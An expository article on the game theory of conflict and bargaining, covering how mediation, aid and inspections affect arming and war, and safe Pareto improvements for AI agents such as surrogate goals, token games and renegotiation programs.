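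An armed side that is offered half doesn't know whether its rival is armed, but it can infer a 69% chance that the rival is. War is then worth 0.50, the same as the offer, so the armed side has no reason to refuse. If the rival were unarmed, the armed side would have known this in direct talks and insisted on 0.72.

Because of the mediator's secrecy, an unarmed side gets an average of 0.29 against an armed one, instead of 0.28, and the armed side gets 0.71. The advantage of being armed therefore falls from 0.22 to 0.21. Arming was only slightly better than not arming, so even this small drop means that it stops being worthwhile when an armed side's chance of war reaches 50%. The share of rivals that arm falls to 54.5%, and the chance of war falls to 27.3%.

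| Situation | Rivals that arm | Armed side's chance of war | Overall chance of war | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 60% | 60% | 36% | 0.736 |
| Direct talks, same arming | 60% | 54% | 32.4% | 0.743 |
| Direct talks, arming adjusts | 66.7% | 60% | 40% | 0.707 |
| Mediator, same arming | 60% | 41.2% | 24.7% | 0.759 |
| Mediator, arming adjusts | 54.5% | 50% | 27.3% | 0.771 |

If 60% of rivals still armed with a mediator, the chance of war would be even lower. But fewer do, which makes an armed side bolder and harder to satisfy with half. The two sides are still better off overall because they spend less on arms.

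The mediator reduces arming without trying to. To get honest answers, she has to discourage an unarmed side from claiming to be armed. She does this by offering armed sides the worst terms they will accept, which also makes arming less attractive. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that an institution designed to discourage arming could do no better, unless it had its own information or money to reward and punish the parties. Even an arbitrator who could impose settlements could not improve on the mediator.

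### The power to walk away

The mediator must be able to meet each side alone, keep what it tells her confidential, and set the rules of the talks, but she needs no army, budget or intelligence service. She must also be willing to abandon the talks. In the example, she walks away from 92% of the pairs in which both sides say they are armed, although both would prefer an equal split to war. If she stayed to help these pairs, unarmed sides would start claiming to be armed.

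Few peace envoys seem likely to do this, but Meirowitz and colleagues consider it realistic. They cite an interview with Gianluca Esposito of the Council of Europe, who took part in mediations connected with the Bosnian war and confirmed that mediators understand the importance of a credible threat to quit. The interview gives the assumption some support, but threatening to leave is easier than leaving when a war will probably follow.

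The rivals must also be unlikely to reach a deal on their own after the mediator leaves. Neither condition has to hold perfectly, because a mediator who can quit may do so more often to compensate. With these numbers, the proof guarantees the full benefit of mediation only if the chance that the mediator cannot bring herself to quit and the chance that the rivals settle without her add up to no more than about 8%.

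Confidentiality also helps only with certain kinds of secrets. Meirowitz and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Fey and Ramsay that a mediator of this kind adds nothing to direct talks if the rivals are uncertain only about each other's costs of war. What a side would win by fighting depends on its rival's strength but not on its rival's costs, so hiding those costs does not make the side any more willing to settle.

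### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The main result holds for a narrow range of arming costs. In the example, the paper's conditions require a cost between about 0.151 and 0.168. Above 0.22, arming is never worthwhile. Below 0.151, talks may not be able to make the outcome any worse. In an earlier draft of the paper, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2016) found that at such low costs, rivals could not do better than both arming and fighting, even without talks.

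The success rate of talks is also an assumption of the model (10% in the example), and the increase in war depends on it. Under the 2016 draft's assumption that talks always prevent as many wars as they can, no stable rate of arming exists. With the numbers used here, arming would remain profitable until 69% of rivals had armed. Beyond that point everyone would be frightened enough to accept an equal split, so nobody would have a reason to pay for arms. In the published version, which also covers less successful talks, arming and war increase whenever talks improve the chance of peace in existing disputes.

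In the model, direct talks make war less likely in a given dispute only because rivals who know each other's strength sometimes fail to settle. Two such armed rivals would both do better with an equal split than with war, but they may still make incompatible demands. Meirowitz and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to peace processes that extremists have derailed, such as the Oslo process after Yitzhak Rabin's assassination in 1995.

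Limiting strength to two levels seems to matter less. Meirowitz and colleagues report that their results extend to a standard model in which strength varies continuously. They also say the results hold if the rivals know something about each other's forces, as long as some uncertainty remains. But if arming were fully visible, a state could arm openly to deter its rival, which is impossible in this model.

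In the model, the prize is fixed and every pair of rivals has a dispute over it, so the model cannot show whether the prospect of talks leads states to start more disputes or claim more territory. It shows only that this prospect makes states more likely to be armed when a dispute comes.

There is little evidence on whether real states respond this way. In a still earlier draft, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013) compared the sizes of government armies in civil conflicts between 1989 and 2003. The armies averaged 273,901 troops where the parties only negotiated directly and 124,277 where there was a mediator. This fits the theory, but governments with large armies may instead be better able to refuse mediation. The published paper omits the comparison.

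Laboratory experiments can control who gets a mediator. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020), Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila had pairs of people negotiate over a resource when each knew only their own strength. Some sent messages about their strength to each other, and others sent them to a mediator. This design can test whether a mediator helps in an existing dispute, but to test the effect on arming, subjects would also have to choose beforehand whether to pay for strength. Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux write in *When Does Mediation Work?* that there is limited causal evidence on when and why mediation succeeds.

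### Making war less destructive

Outsiders can also reduce the damage a war does, for instance by paying for reconstruction. In *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz and colleagues find that such help makes war more likely if it reduces the damage whether or not the parties armed. In this model, only one side, the challenger, can arm. The other side, the leader, does not see whether the challenger has armed, and makes a single offer that the challenger accepts or refuses.

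Suppose an armed challenger would win a war 40% of the time and an unarmed one 10% of the time. War leaves 0.6 of the prize if the challenger is armed and 0.8 if it is not, because stronger challengers fight more destructive wars. Fighting is then worth 0.24 of the prize to an armed challenger and 0.08 to an unarmed one. The leader can offer 0.24 and avoid war, or offer 0.08 and risk that the challenger is armed and fights.

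If the leader makes the low offer, it gains 0.16 when the challenger is unarmed and loses 0.40, all of the war damage, when the challenger is armed. The low offer is therefore worth the risk if the challenger arms less than 29% of the time. Being armed gains the challenger 0.16 whenever the leader makes the low offer, so if arms cost 0.08, they are worth buying when the leader makes that offer more than half the time. In equilibrium, the challenger arms 29% of the time, the leader makes the low offer half the time, and the chance of war is about 14%.

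The table shows how different interventions change this, if both sides expect them in advance.

| Intervention | Challenger arms | Leader makes low offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 50% | 14.3% |
| War does half as much damage | 53.5% | 34.8% | 18.6% |
| Aid raises an unarmed challenger's chance of winning to 15% | 23.1% | 66.7% | 15.4% |
| Aid raises an armed challenger's chance of winning to 45% | 32.2% | 42.1% | 13.6% |
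| Arms cost half as much | 28.6% | 25% | 7.1% |
| Inspectors have a 25% chance of revealing whether the challenger is armed | 28.6% | 33.3% if they fail | 7.1% |

When war does half as much damage, an armed challenger can expect more from fighting, so the leader has to offer more to be sure that every challenger will accept. The leader also has less to lose from a war. It is therefore willing to risk a low offer, which an armed challenger would reject, even when the challenger is quite likely to be armed. The leader makes the low offer less often than before, but the challenger arms so much more often that war becomes more likely.

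The expected damage from war still falls by about a third, because the wars are much milder. The extra spending on arms cancels this gain exactly, so the joint payoff stays at 0.92. The challenger gains 0.08 and the leader loses the same amount. An outsider that cares more about destruction than about military budgets might think the intervention worthwhile.

Targeting aid at the most destructive wars does not solve the problem. The formula for the chance of war in the 2020 working paper implies that this would make war more likely, although the paper suggests in places that it would make war less likely. Reducing the damage only in wars with armed challengers also makes war more likely.

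Aid that helps the challenger win can make war more or less likely, depending on which challengers it helps most. Aid that mainly strengthens unarmed challengers narrows the gap between them and armed ones. The leader then has less to fear from making a low offer and does so more often, which makes war more likely. Aid that works best for challengers who have already armed, such as military advisers or communications equipment, makes war less likely. It encourages some extra arming, but it also makes the leader's offers more generous, which lowers the risk of war by more than the extra arming raises it.

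In the model, cheaper arms reduce the chance of war. When arms cost less, the leader has to make the low offer less often to keep the challenger from always arming. The challenger arms no more often than before, because how often it arms depends on what the leader stands to gain and lose. Meirowitz and colleagues suggest that discounted American arms sales to Taiwan may promote peace in this way. Kosovo is a difficult case for the theory, because the rebels there stepped up their attacks after weapons became available from Albania. The prediction assumes that the leader knows arms have become cheaper and responds with better offers.

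Making arms more expensive can also backfire. Raising their cost from 0.08 to 0.15 would nearly double the chance of war, to 27%. Above 0.16, the challenger would stop arming and war would disappear. A weak arms embargo could therefore be worse than none, while a strict one would bring peace.

These results are less certain if the challenger can choose how much to arm. Meirowitz and colleagues show that the payoffs stay the same in that case, but they prove the result about the chance of war only when costs and benefits rise in proportion to arming. Otherwise, they rely on numerical calculations for one family of examples.

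Inspections reduce the secrecy that causes war in this model. If the inspectors succeed, the leader knows what it must offer and there is no war. If they fail, the leader offers more than it would without inspections, because an unarmed challenger now risks being found out and must have something to gain from staying unarmed. The leader keeps the whole benefit, so it has a reason to help pay for the inspectors. But inspections do not necessarily reduce arming. If they always succeeded, the challenger in this example would arm openly every time, and the leader would give it 0.24 to keep the peace.

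## Safe Pareto improvements for AI agents

The safeguards described so far leave bargainers free to demand more. Researchers who study bargaining between AI systems have proposed a safeguard that would keep demands the same. Two AI agents would commit to making conflict less harmful and to bargaining as if it were as harmful as before. In the small model of the first section, both sides gained when the harm from conflict halved and neither changed its strategy.

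A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were, meaning how they would have bargained without the change. It is "safe" because nobody has to predict how the original bargaining would have gone.

The proposal relies on commitments that people can rarely make. An AI agent might hand a negotiation to another program whose instructions the counterpart can inspect, so the agent cannot go back on its word. DiGiovanni points out that the same ability could cause conflict. Suppose two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but can check each other's commitments only after a delay. Both may commit before discovering that their demands are incompatible.

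### Surrogate goals and simulated conflict

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal given to an agent so that threats target that goal instead of what the agent's principal cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name a year later, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies worst-case risks from advanced AI.

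In Baumann's 2017 post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can extort money by threatening to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses and he carries out that threat, she stays alive. She should still give in about as often as before, so this surrogate goal doesn't protect her money.

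People cannot easily change their goals like this, but developers might build an AI system with a surrogate goal from the start. The surrogate goal should concern something rare, so that it does not distract the system when nobody is threatening it. It should also be unrelated to the original goal. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a death threat would target both goals.

Bob also has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. If he thinks she is pretending, he will threaten her life as before, which leaves her no worse off than if she had never changed her goals. Once she has the new goal, she has a reason to hide it, because telling people about it invites threats. She can therefore announce the change more easily before making it.

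The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had independently considered a similar idea, objected that an agent would not want to keep such a goal. If nobody would make the sphere except as a threat, Alice's simplest defence is to stop caring about it. Baumann replies that designers could also make Alice value keeping her new goals, though it is unclear how. Yudkowsky preferred a surrogate goal of preventing something that also sometimes happens naturally, because the agent would then have another reason to keep the goal.

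In simulated conflict, by contrast, two agents bargain according to their original strategies, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The loser gives up what it would have lost in the war, without the destruction. The loser must be unable to reject the result and start a real war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent, with important differences. Simulated conflict is one use of a renegotiation program, which replaces a bad outcome with one that both sides prefer. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies such programs in general.

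### Delegates who play a harmless game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formalized these ideas in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, have a desert with oil between them. Each country can demand the desert or leave it to the other, with or without an army. If both send armies to claim the desert, they fight a devastating war. A country with an army can invade one without, so each is better off with an army, whatever the other does. Each parliament leaves the decision to an expert commission because it trusts the commission's judgment more than its own.

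The parliaments do not know what their commissions will do, but they can still improve the result. They tell both commissions not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. They could enforce this through the commissioners' pay. If both commissions would have sent armies, each now sends an unarmed leader to claim the desert, and there is no war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one, since otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

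This argument requires that the delegates ignore strictly dominated options, meaning options that are worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. The delegates must also play games with the same structure in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) also assumes. Two games have the same structure if, after renaming the options, each player's payoffs in one game equal that player's payoffs in the other, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

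The second assumption is reasonable for delegates who care only about the payoffs in their instructions. The members of a human commission might be bolder if they knew that nobody would die, regardless of how they were paid. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by assuming that delegates have no conflicting interests of their own.

Sometimes only one party needs to commit. In another example, two owners each send a robot to work on one of two projects, and each owner prefers a different project. The second robot guards a shared resource closely because the first would otherwise steal it. If the first owner commits her robot not to steal, the second robot can stop guarding, which makes both robots more productive. But the change might also make the first owner's favourite project more likely, giving the second owner a reason to object. The first owner therefore also instructs her robot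 to value the possible results as it did when it could steal, so that the choice between projects has the same structure as before.

### Why demands stay the same

In the desert example, the delegates still fear a clash but their countries no longer do. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe a version of Chicken in which the parties' own payoffs keep the same structure. Two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. Player 2 can also concede, which gives 8 to player 1 and nothing to player 2. Conceding is always worse for player 2 than swerving, so neither player expects it.

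The players may be unable to agree on an ordinary deal. Tossing a coin to decide who dares would give each player 3 on average, but a player who expects to dare while the other swerves will hold out for 5. A player may also pretend to expect this in order to get better terms.

The option to concede is useful because it produces a total payoff of 8, while no other outcome produces more than 6. To use it, the players first play a token game in which each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and they reveal the papers together. The words have no effect by themselves, but the players have already committed to what they will do after each result. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes, and player 1 keeps 5 of the 8 and hands over 3. If both write "dare", they draw lots to decide whether both really dare or both really swerve. The chance that both really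 dare is 5 in 12, which gives each player an expected payoff of −2.

Each payoff v from the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in the token game, which makes no result worse. The payoff for mutual daring rises from −9 to −2, for swerving against a player who dares from 1 to 3, and for mutual swerving from 3 to 4. The payoff for daring against a player who swerves stays at 5.

The players have no reason to become bolder, because the gains and losses from daring shrink in proportion. In the original game, daring gains a player 2 if the other swerves and loses 10 if the other dares. In the token game, it gains 1 or loses 5. In both games, daring is worthwhile only if the other player is at least five times as likely to swerve as to dare.

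If the players made mutual daring less harmful and changed nothing else, daring would still gain 2 but lose only 3. The table compares the three games when both players choose at random, with probabilities at which neither would gain by changing strategy. Its figures are illustrative and calculated from the paper's payoffs.

| Game | Both dare | One dares (darer, swerver) | Both swerve | Chance that each dares | Average payoff |
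|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −9 each | 5, 1 | 3 each | 17% | 2.67 |
| Only mutual daring improves | −2 each | 5, 1 | 3 each | 40% | 2.20 |
| Token game | −2 each | 5, 3 | 4 each | 17% | 3.83 |

Improving only the worst outcome raises the chance that both dare from about 3% to 16% and leaves both players worse off. The token game avoids this by also improving the payoffs for swerving.

The agreement works only if the players keep to it after a bad result. When both have written "dare", both would rather swerve for certain than risk really daring. If they expected to break the agreement at that point, they would lose nothing by writing "dare". The mediator in the previous section had a similar problem, because she had to abandon talks she could have saved.

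Players may also disagree about which SPI to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of SPI on randomly generated games, 50,000 for each of seven sizes. Allowing payments between the players made SPIs much more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make choosing an SPI harder, because the players could divide the gains in many ways.

### Selling a claim that pays after conflict

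Another scheme from Sauerberg and Oesterheld involves an outside investor. Suppose player 2 cannot concede, so no outcome produces more than 6. The players agree that both will really swerve, whatever they write in the token game. If both write "dare", however, they must pay a total of 24 to whoever holds a financial contract they sold in advance. Each then gets 3 from swerving and pays 12, which leaves −9, the same as if both had dared. After any other result, the contract pays nothing and the players pay each other to reproduce the original payoffs.

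An investor who thinks there is a 1 in 36 chance that both players will write "dare" should pay up to two-thirds for this contract. At that price, each player gains a third, whatever happens next. Unlike with insurance, the players receive money at the start and pay after a conflict, so each has as much to lose as before.

The scheme has its own risk of moral hazard. If the players could commit to aggressive strategies before the sale, they could raise the price by making a payout more likely. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the players make no such commitments. They also assume that the investor cannot influence the game, which rules out deals like Hovnanian's, in which the buyer of swaps arranged the default that would trigger them. The players must also not learn the price until they have finished playing, because they could infer from it how likely the investor thought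 a conflict was, and might play differently.

### The caravan and the bandits

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves the demands in the parties' original strategies unchanged, but parties who expect to use one may choose more aggressive strategies to begin with. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard. A 2026 post in the Center on Long-Term Risk's publication list, *Research*, identifies the incentive to make higher demands as one of three obstacles to agreeing on an SPI.

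The strength of this incentive depends on who still bears the cost of conflict. In the token game with payments, the SPI halves every payoff and adds 2.5. This does not change which delegate does better on average, so someone choosing between a cautious and an aggressive delegate would rank them the same way with or without the SPI, though they might be more willing to enter a dispute with it. Aliceland is more strongly tempted to appoint a more aggressive commission, because the country itself has little to lose from a clash, even though its commission still treats one as a disaster.

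Vojta Kovarik illustrated this problem with a merchant's caravan and a group of bandits. The caravan earns $10, and each side needs $1 for food. If armed bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in, $2 worth of goods gets trampled and the two sides split the rest, leaving each with 3 after food. If the caravan resists, the goods are lost and both sides suffer injuries, leaving each at −2.

Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan treats them as if they were armed. If the caravan gives in, nothing gets trampled and each side ends up with 4. If it resists, it keeps its goods and ends up with 9, while the bandits lose only the cost of their food.

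| Payoffs (merchant, bandits) | Bandits come armed, without the SPI | Bandits come unarmed, with the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan follows the same strategy as before, both sides gain from the SPI. But the merchant decides how the caravan will respond, and the bandits' leader decides whether to use the SPI. The bandits do better with the SPI whatever the response: they get 4 instead of 3 if the caravan doesn't resist, and −1 instead of −2 if it does. The merchant can foresee that they will use it and so tells the caravan to resist. This is the only equilibrium, and it leaves the bandits with −1 instead of the 3 they had without the SPI.

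This result may be acceptable when the other party is a group of bandits, since they are thieves and nobody gets hurt. If they could earn 1 by becoming farmers, they would do so, and the merchant would trade in peace. The result is worse when the other party provides a useful service. Kovarik points out that they might be rangers who keep the forest free of monsters, or an investor who wants to build a bridge. If they expect the merchant to refuse to pay, they will not provide the service. With his numbers, the merchant then does best to stay at home and gets 0, and the rangers get 1 from other work. Each would have got 3 if the SPI had never existed. Lenders in the credit default swap model refuse good loans for a similar reason, because they expect borrowers to claim falsely that they cannot pay.

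Bargainers can become more aggressive without planning to. Suppose many merchants send out caravans, some of which always resist and some of which always give in. If nine in ten groups of bandits use the SPI, caravans that resist earn 7.9 on average and those that give in earn 3.9. Merchants who copy whatever earns most will then send out more caravans that resist, even if they have never heard of the SPI. Resisting earns more whenever more than half of the bandits come unarmed.

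Repeated dealings can prevent this. If the same merchant and bandits meet indefinitely and care about their long-run average payoff, the caravan giving in under the SPI can be an equilibrium, because the bandits can bring back their weapons if it starts to resist. But this is only one of many possible equilibria.

The bandits do best to reject the SPI if they can visibly commit to a decision before the merchant chooses, or if the merchant can predict their decision. The merchant then has to choose between payoffs of 3 and −2, so the caravan gives in and the bandits keep their 3. Rejecting the SPI protects the bandits from the merchant's tougher strategy, but both sides miss out on the extra 1 they could have gained.

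### Can the parties ignore the safeguard?

Kovarik concludes that SPIs work fully as intended only if the parties behave, in every other decision, as if SPIs did not exist. Oesterheld replies that he and Conitzer already knew this and that the condition is not always unrealistic. Someone who will hand their affairs to an AI system in 20 years may make many decisions before then that depend on the system's surrogate goal. The problem is smaller if an agent changes its own goals now and bases all later decisions on the new ones, or if the SPI covers a single isolated dispute.

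He gave the example of two people who send lawyers to negotiate and agree to pay them according to the results of the modified game. The lawyers know that a clash would not really hurt their clients, but it would still reduce their own pay, so if a client begged a lawyer never to give in, the lawyer would have good reason to ignore this. The client could still hire a more aggressive lawyer, although Oesterheld doubted that people can easily tell how aggressive lawyers are. Kovarik suspected they are better at it than they realise.

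According to another reply, the SPI may not have to be an agreement. A caravan could announce that it will treat toy guns like real ones. If it is known for keeping its word, bandits might use toy guns against it and real guns against everyone else, giving it an advantage over its rivals.

A caravan that resists every attack keeps a promise to treat toy guns and real guns alike, so that promise does not stop the merchant from choosing this policy on the grounds that most of the guns are toys. To protect the bandits, the caravan must promise to choose the policy that would be best if all guns were real, and to follow it against toy guns too. The reply argued that bandits should accept only this stronger promise.

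Kovarik agreed that the stronger promise would solve the problem, but could not see how human institutions would make it. Once SPIs are common, it is hard to say what a merchant would have done in a world where nobody had invented them, because that world might have had a very different history. He thought the promise was more realistic for a very powerful AI system. Foreknowledge independence, discussed in the next section, is an attempt to state such a condition precisely.

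### Keeping threats equally attractive

Toy guns are cheaper than real ones, so a caravan that fears both equally may attract more attacks. Baumann had already argued that surrogate goals should avoid such effects. He calls a surrogate goal threatener-neutral if it makes threatening the agent neither more nor less attractive.

If the surrogate goal leaves threateners worse off, they have a reason to punish agents for adopting it. They would do so by harming the original goal, since the agent still cares about that goal when it decides whether to adopt the surrogate. If the surrogate goal leaves threateners better off, they will make more threats and extort more resources. Alice's surrogate goal might have this effect, because death threats are illegal and threats to make platinum spheres presumably are not. Kovarik's SPI has the first problem, because the bandits' payoff falls from 3 to −1.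 He suggests that a side payment might compensate them, but leaves the details open.

Neutrality is hard to achieve even if both sides want it. New mining methods could make platinum spheres cheap, or demand from other industries could make them expensive, and the cost may differ between threateners. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate goal that becomes easier or harder to threaten in the same circumstances as the original goal.

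Private information makes surrogate goals even harder to implement, and *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats this as a key obstacle. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) models a threatener who can threaten either the target's original goal or its surrogate goal. The threatener knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, including through damage to its reputation, but the target does not. The threatener targets the surrogate goal only if it would lose less by carrying out that threat.

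If the two threats cost the threatener the same on average, the surrogate goal deflects only half of all threats. The target can deflect more by choosing a surrogate goal that costs the threatener less to threaten, but this strengthens the threatener's bargaining position. In the model, the target's concessions rise by up to half of what the threatener saves. The table applies Baumann's formulas to fully credible threats, with amounts in standard deviations of the threatener's private cost.

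| How much cheaper the surrogate threat is on average | Threats deflected | Average rise in the target's concessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |

Even in the first row, where the surrogate goal is neutral on average, the target concedes more. The threatener uses the surrogate threat when that is easier and the original threat otherwise, so having both options can only help it.

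A surrogate goal can still be worth having if the original threat is bad enough. Suppose carrying out a threat would lower the target's payoff by 100, and the threatener would do so 5% of the time. Deflecting 76% of threats would then prevent an average loss of 3.8, far more than the extra 0.60 the target concedes. If the threat would lower the payoff by only 10, deflection would prevent an average loss of 0.38, and the surrogate goal would leave the target worse off.

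DiGiovanni describes how the target can offer the threatener a small advantage. For example, the target might respond to a surrogate threat that costs 10 to carry out as it would to an equally credible original threat that costs 11. The threatener then prefers the surrogate threat but has little reason to demand more. If the threatener doubts that the target will keep its word, the target can offer a larger advantage to compensate. An agent could follow this policy without changing its goals in general.

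An agent's demands also depend on when it adopts the surrogate goal. If it adopts the goal first and then decides how to bargain, it will fear threats against that goal and has no reason to make bolder demands. If its principal fixes the demands first, knowing that the surrogate goal will follow, the principal, like Kovarik's merchant, has nothing to lose from threats against that goal. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

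## How counterparts can refuse to reward higher demands

A party that expects an SPI to embolden the other side can refuse to take part. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects AI systems to do this, joining an SPI only if that gives the other side no incentive to demand more. To judge this, an AI has to know what the other side would have demanded if the AI had declined to join. That might mean declining after the other side has settled on its demands, or the other side knowing from the start that the AI would decline, and the demands can differ between the two cases.

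### Demands with and without the safeguard

An SPI is demand-preserving if applying it to the parties' original strategies leaves their demands unchanged. In the Center's example, two AIs negotiate over what values to give a successor. One demands a 50% share for its values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With the SPI, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both try to seize control without using the device.

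Demand preservation alone does not prevent moral hazard, since the second AI may have chosen 80% only because it knew that nobody would use the device. Two stricter conditions therefore cover how a party chooses its original strategy. Participation independence requires the party's demands to be the same as if its counterpart had not joined the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires them to be the same as if the party had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not join.

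The Center describes an agent that meets the first of these conditions and violates the second. It demands 60% whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the counterpart would stay out.

An example with invented numbers shows why an agent might do this. Suppose it has 100 to divide with a counterpart that will certainly accept an equal split and has a 70% chance of also accepting 40. A refusal leads to conflict, which leaves both with nothing, or with 40 each if both have joined the SPI. Demanding 60 is worth 42 on average if they have not both joined and 54 if they have. The agent must set its demand before it learns whether the counterpart has joined, and it thinks there is an 80% chance that the counterpart has. Demanding 60 is therefore worth 51.6 on average, slightly more than the 50 it would certainly get from an equal split.

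| What the agent expects | What the counterpart does | Demand | Chance of conflict | Counterpart's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the counterpart will stay out | Stays out | 50 | 0% | 50 |
| It thinks the counterpart will probably join | Joins | 60 | 30% | 40 |
| It thinks the counterpart will probably join | Stays out | 60 | 30% | 28 |

Once the agent has settled on 60, the counterpart does better by joining, but it would have done better still if the agent had never expected it to join. The small model in the first section gives a similar result. If the proposer fixed its demand at 0.65 in advance, the responder would get 0.392 by joining and 0.378 by staying out, compared with 0.4125 before the safeguard existed.

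The argument for participation independence is that if the other side's demands do not depend on whether a party joins, joining cannot weaken that party's bargaining position. This argument is enough for a counterpart that takes the demands it faces as given.

The Center is less sure of the argument for foreknowledge independence, though it reports that some researchers consider the condition important. One advantage of the condition is that it protects agents who never join. In the example, a counterpart that never joins has a 30% chance of conflict with an agent that hoped it would join, but no conflict with an agent that knew it wouldn't join. A developer who gave an AI an SPI without foreknowledge independence could therefore cause conflicts with AIs that don't use SPIs.

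The table suggests another reason to refuse such SPIs. A counterpart with a firm reputation for refusing them would face a demand of 50 and get 50, while one with a reputation for joining would get 40. The counterpart therefore does best to reject an SPI that violates foreknowledge independence, as long as the other side can predict the refusal. The same is true of the bandits when the merchant can predict their choice.

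Foreknowledge independence may be harder to achieve, because it also covers choices that developers make long before any negotiation, such as how to train the AI. The Center has not decided whether this condition is necessary. Its formal definitions of all three conditions are also provisional, and it may not endorse them after more thought. One difficulty is defining a strategy's "demands" precisely.

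### A program that renegotiates after a clash

Two AIs that have each committed to demanding 60% could avoid conflict if each promised to withdraw its demand when the other's is incompatible. But an AI that makes this promise gives the other a reason to demand a lot and wait for it to back down. A renegotiation program avoids this by keeping its demand until the clash has occurred, and then changing only the outcome of the clash.

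DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé explain how such programs work in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In their Scheduling Game, two people send AI assistants to agree on a meeting time. If both assistants choose slot 1, the first person gets a payoff of 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each person 1. If the assistants choose different slots, the people don't meet and both get 0.

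Each person submits a program without seeing the other's. The programs then read each other's code and choose a slot. Suppose each person thinks the other's program probably insists on its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that can never give way. Each person's best reply is then a program that always picks their own favourite. If both people reason like this, their programs choose slots 1 and 2, and the two people do not meet.

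A renegotiation program contains the original strategy, called the default program, and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones. The table goes through the program's code line by line, assuming that each default program always picks its owner's favourite slot and that both rules replace a missed meeting with slot 3.

| Line | What the program does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
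| 1 | Checks whether the other program can renegotiate too | It can |
| 2 | Works out what the two defaults would do against each other | They choose slots 1 and 2, so there is no meeting |
| 3 | Checks whether both rules replace this outcome with the same better one | Both rules give slot 3 |
| 4 | If they do, plays its part in the better outcome | They meet in slot 3 and get 1 each |
| 5–6 | If they do not, plays its part in the default outcome | Does not apply |
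| 7–8 | If the other program cannot renegotiate, runs its default against that program | Does not apply |

The demands in the defaults are the same on every path through the code, so the SPI is demand-preserving. It also satisfies participation independence, because each person chooses a default without seeing whether the other's program can renegotiate. But the code doesn't ensure foreknowledge independence, because someone who expects the other program to renegotiate may still choose a bolder default.

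### Why each player would choose to renegotiate

Both players gain if both renegotiate, but each has to want to renegotiate without knowing what the other has chosen. DiGiovanni and his colleagues prove that each player does, whatever its default, if it is certain that nobody will punish it for being able to renegotiate. A player is not punished if, whenever the two programs fail to renegotiate, the other player's program responds to its renegotiation program exactly as it would have responded to the default inside it.

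Given this assumption, putting a default inside a renegotiation program never leaves a player worse off than using the default alone. The two options do equally well if the other player's program cannot renegotiate or would renegotiate to a different outcome, because the defaults then apply. The renegotiation program does better if both programs would replace the clash with the same better outcome. A player who breaks ties in favour of renegotiating will therefore always choose the renegotiation program. This holds even if the players predict each other incorrectly.

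A program can punish renegotiation by accident, though DiGiovanni and his colleagues find it implausible that a player would treat two programs differently when both treat that player the same. In their example, a program for the second player gives way only if the other program's code reads "always slot 1". If it applies that condition literally, it won't give way to a renegotiation program that contains this instruction, because the code as a whole reads differently. The first player would then get 0 instead of the 3 it would have got with the plain instruction. Against a program that insists on slot 2 but will renegotiate to slot 3, the first player gains only 1 by renegotiating. It should therefore renegotiate only if it thinks such programs are at least three times as likely as those that apply the condition literally.

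Better-written programs would respond to what the other program does instead of how its code is written. However, an agent that adapts its demands to every detail of its counterpart may be easy to exploit, because the counterpart can choose those details to win concessions. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits this point to James Faville and Lukas Finnveden. The agent may therefore prefer to respond to a coarse sign, such as whether the counterpart uses SPIs at all. If it takes SPI use to mean that the counterpart is anxious to avoid conflict, it may stay out of the SPI and demand more. The proof assumes that players are certain this will not happen.

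### The Pareto meet minimum

Even players who all want to renegotiate may disagree about what should replace a clash. In the Scheduling Game, the first player wants a missed meeting to become a meeting in slot 1, and the second wants slot 2. With the program above, they still don't meet if their renegotiation rules differ in any way, so they face the original bargaining problem again when choosing an SPI.

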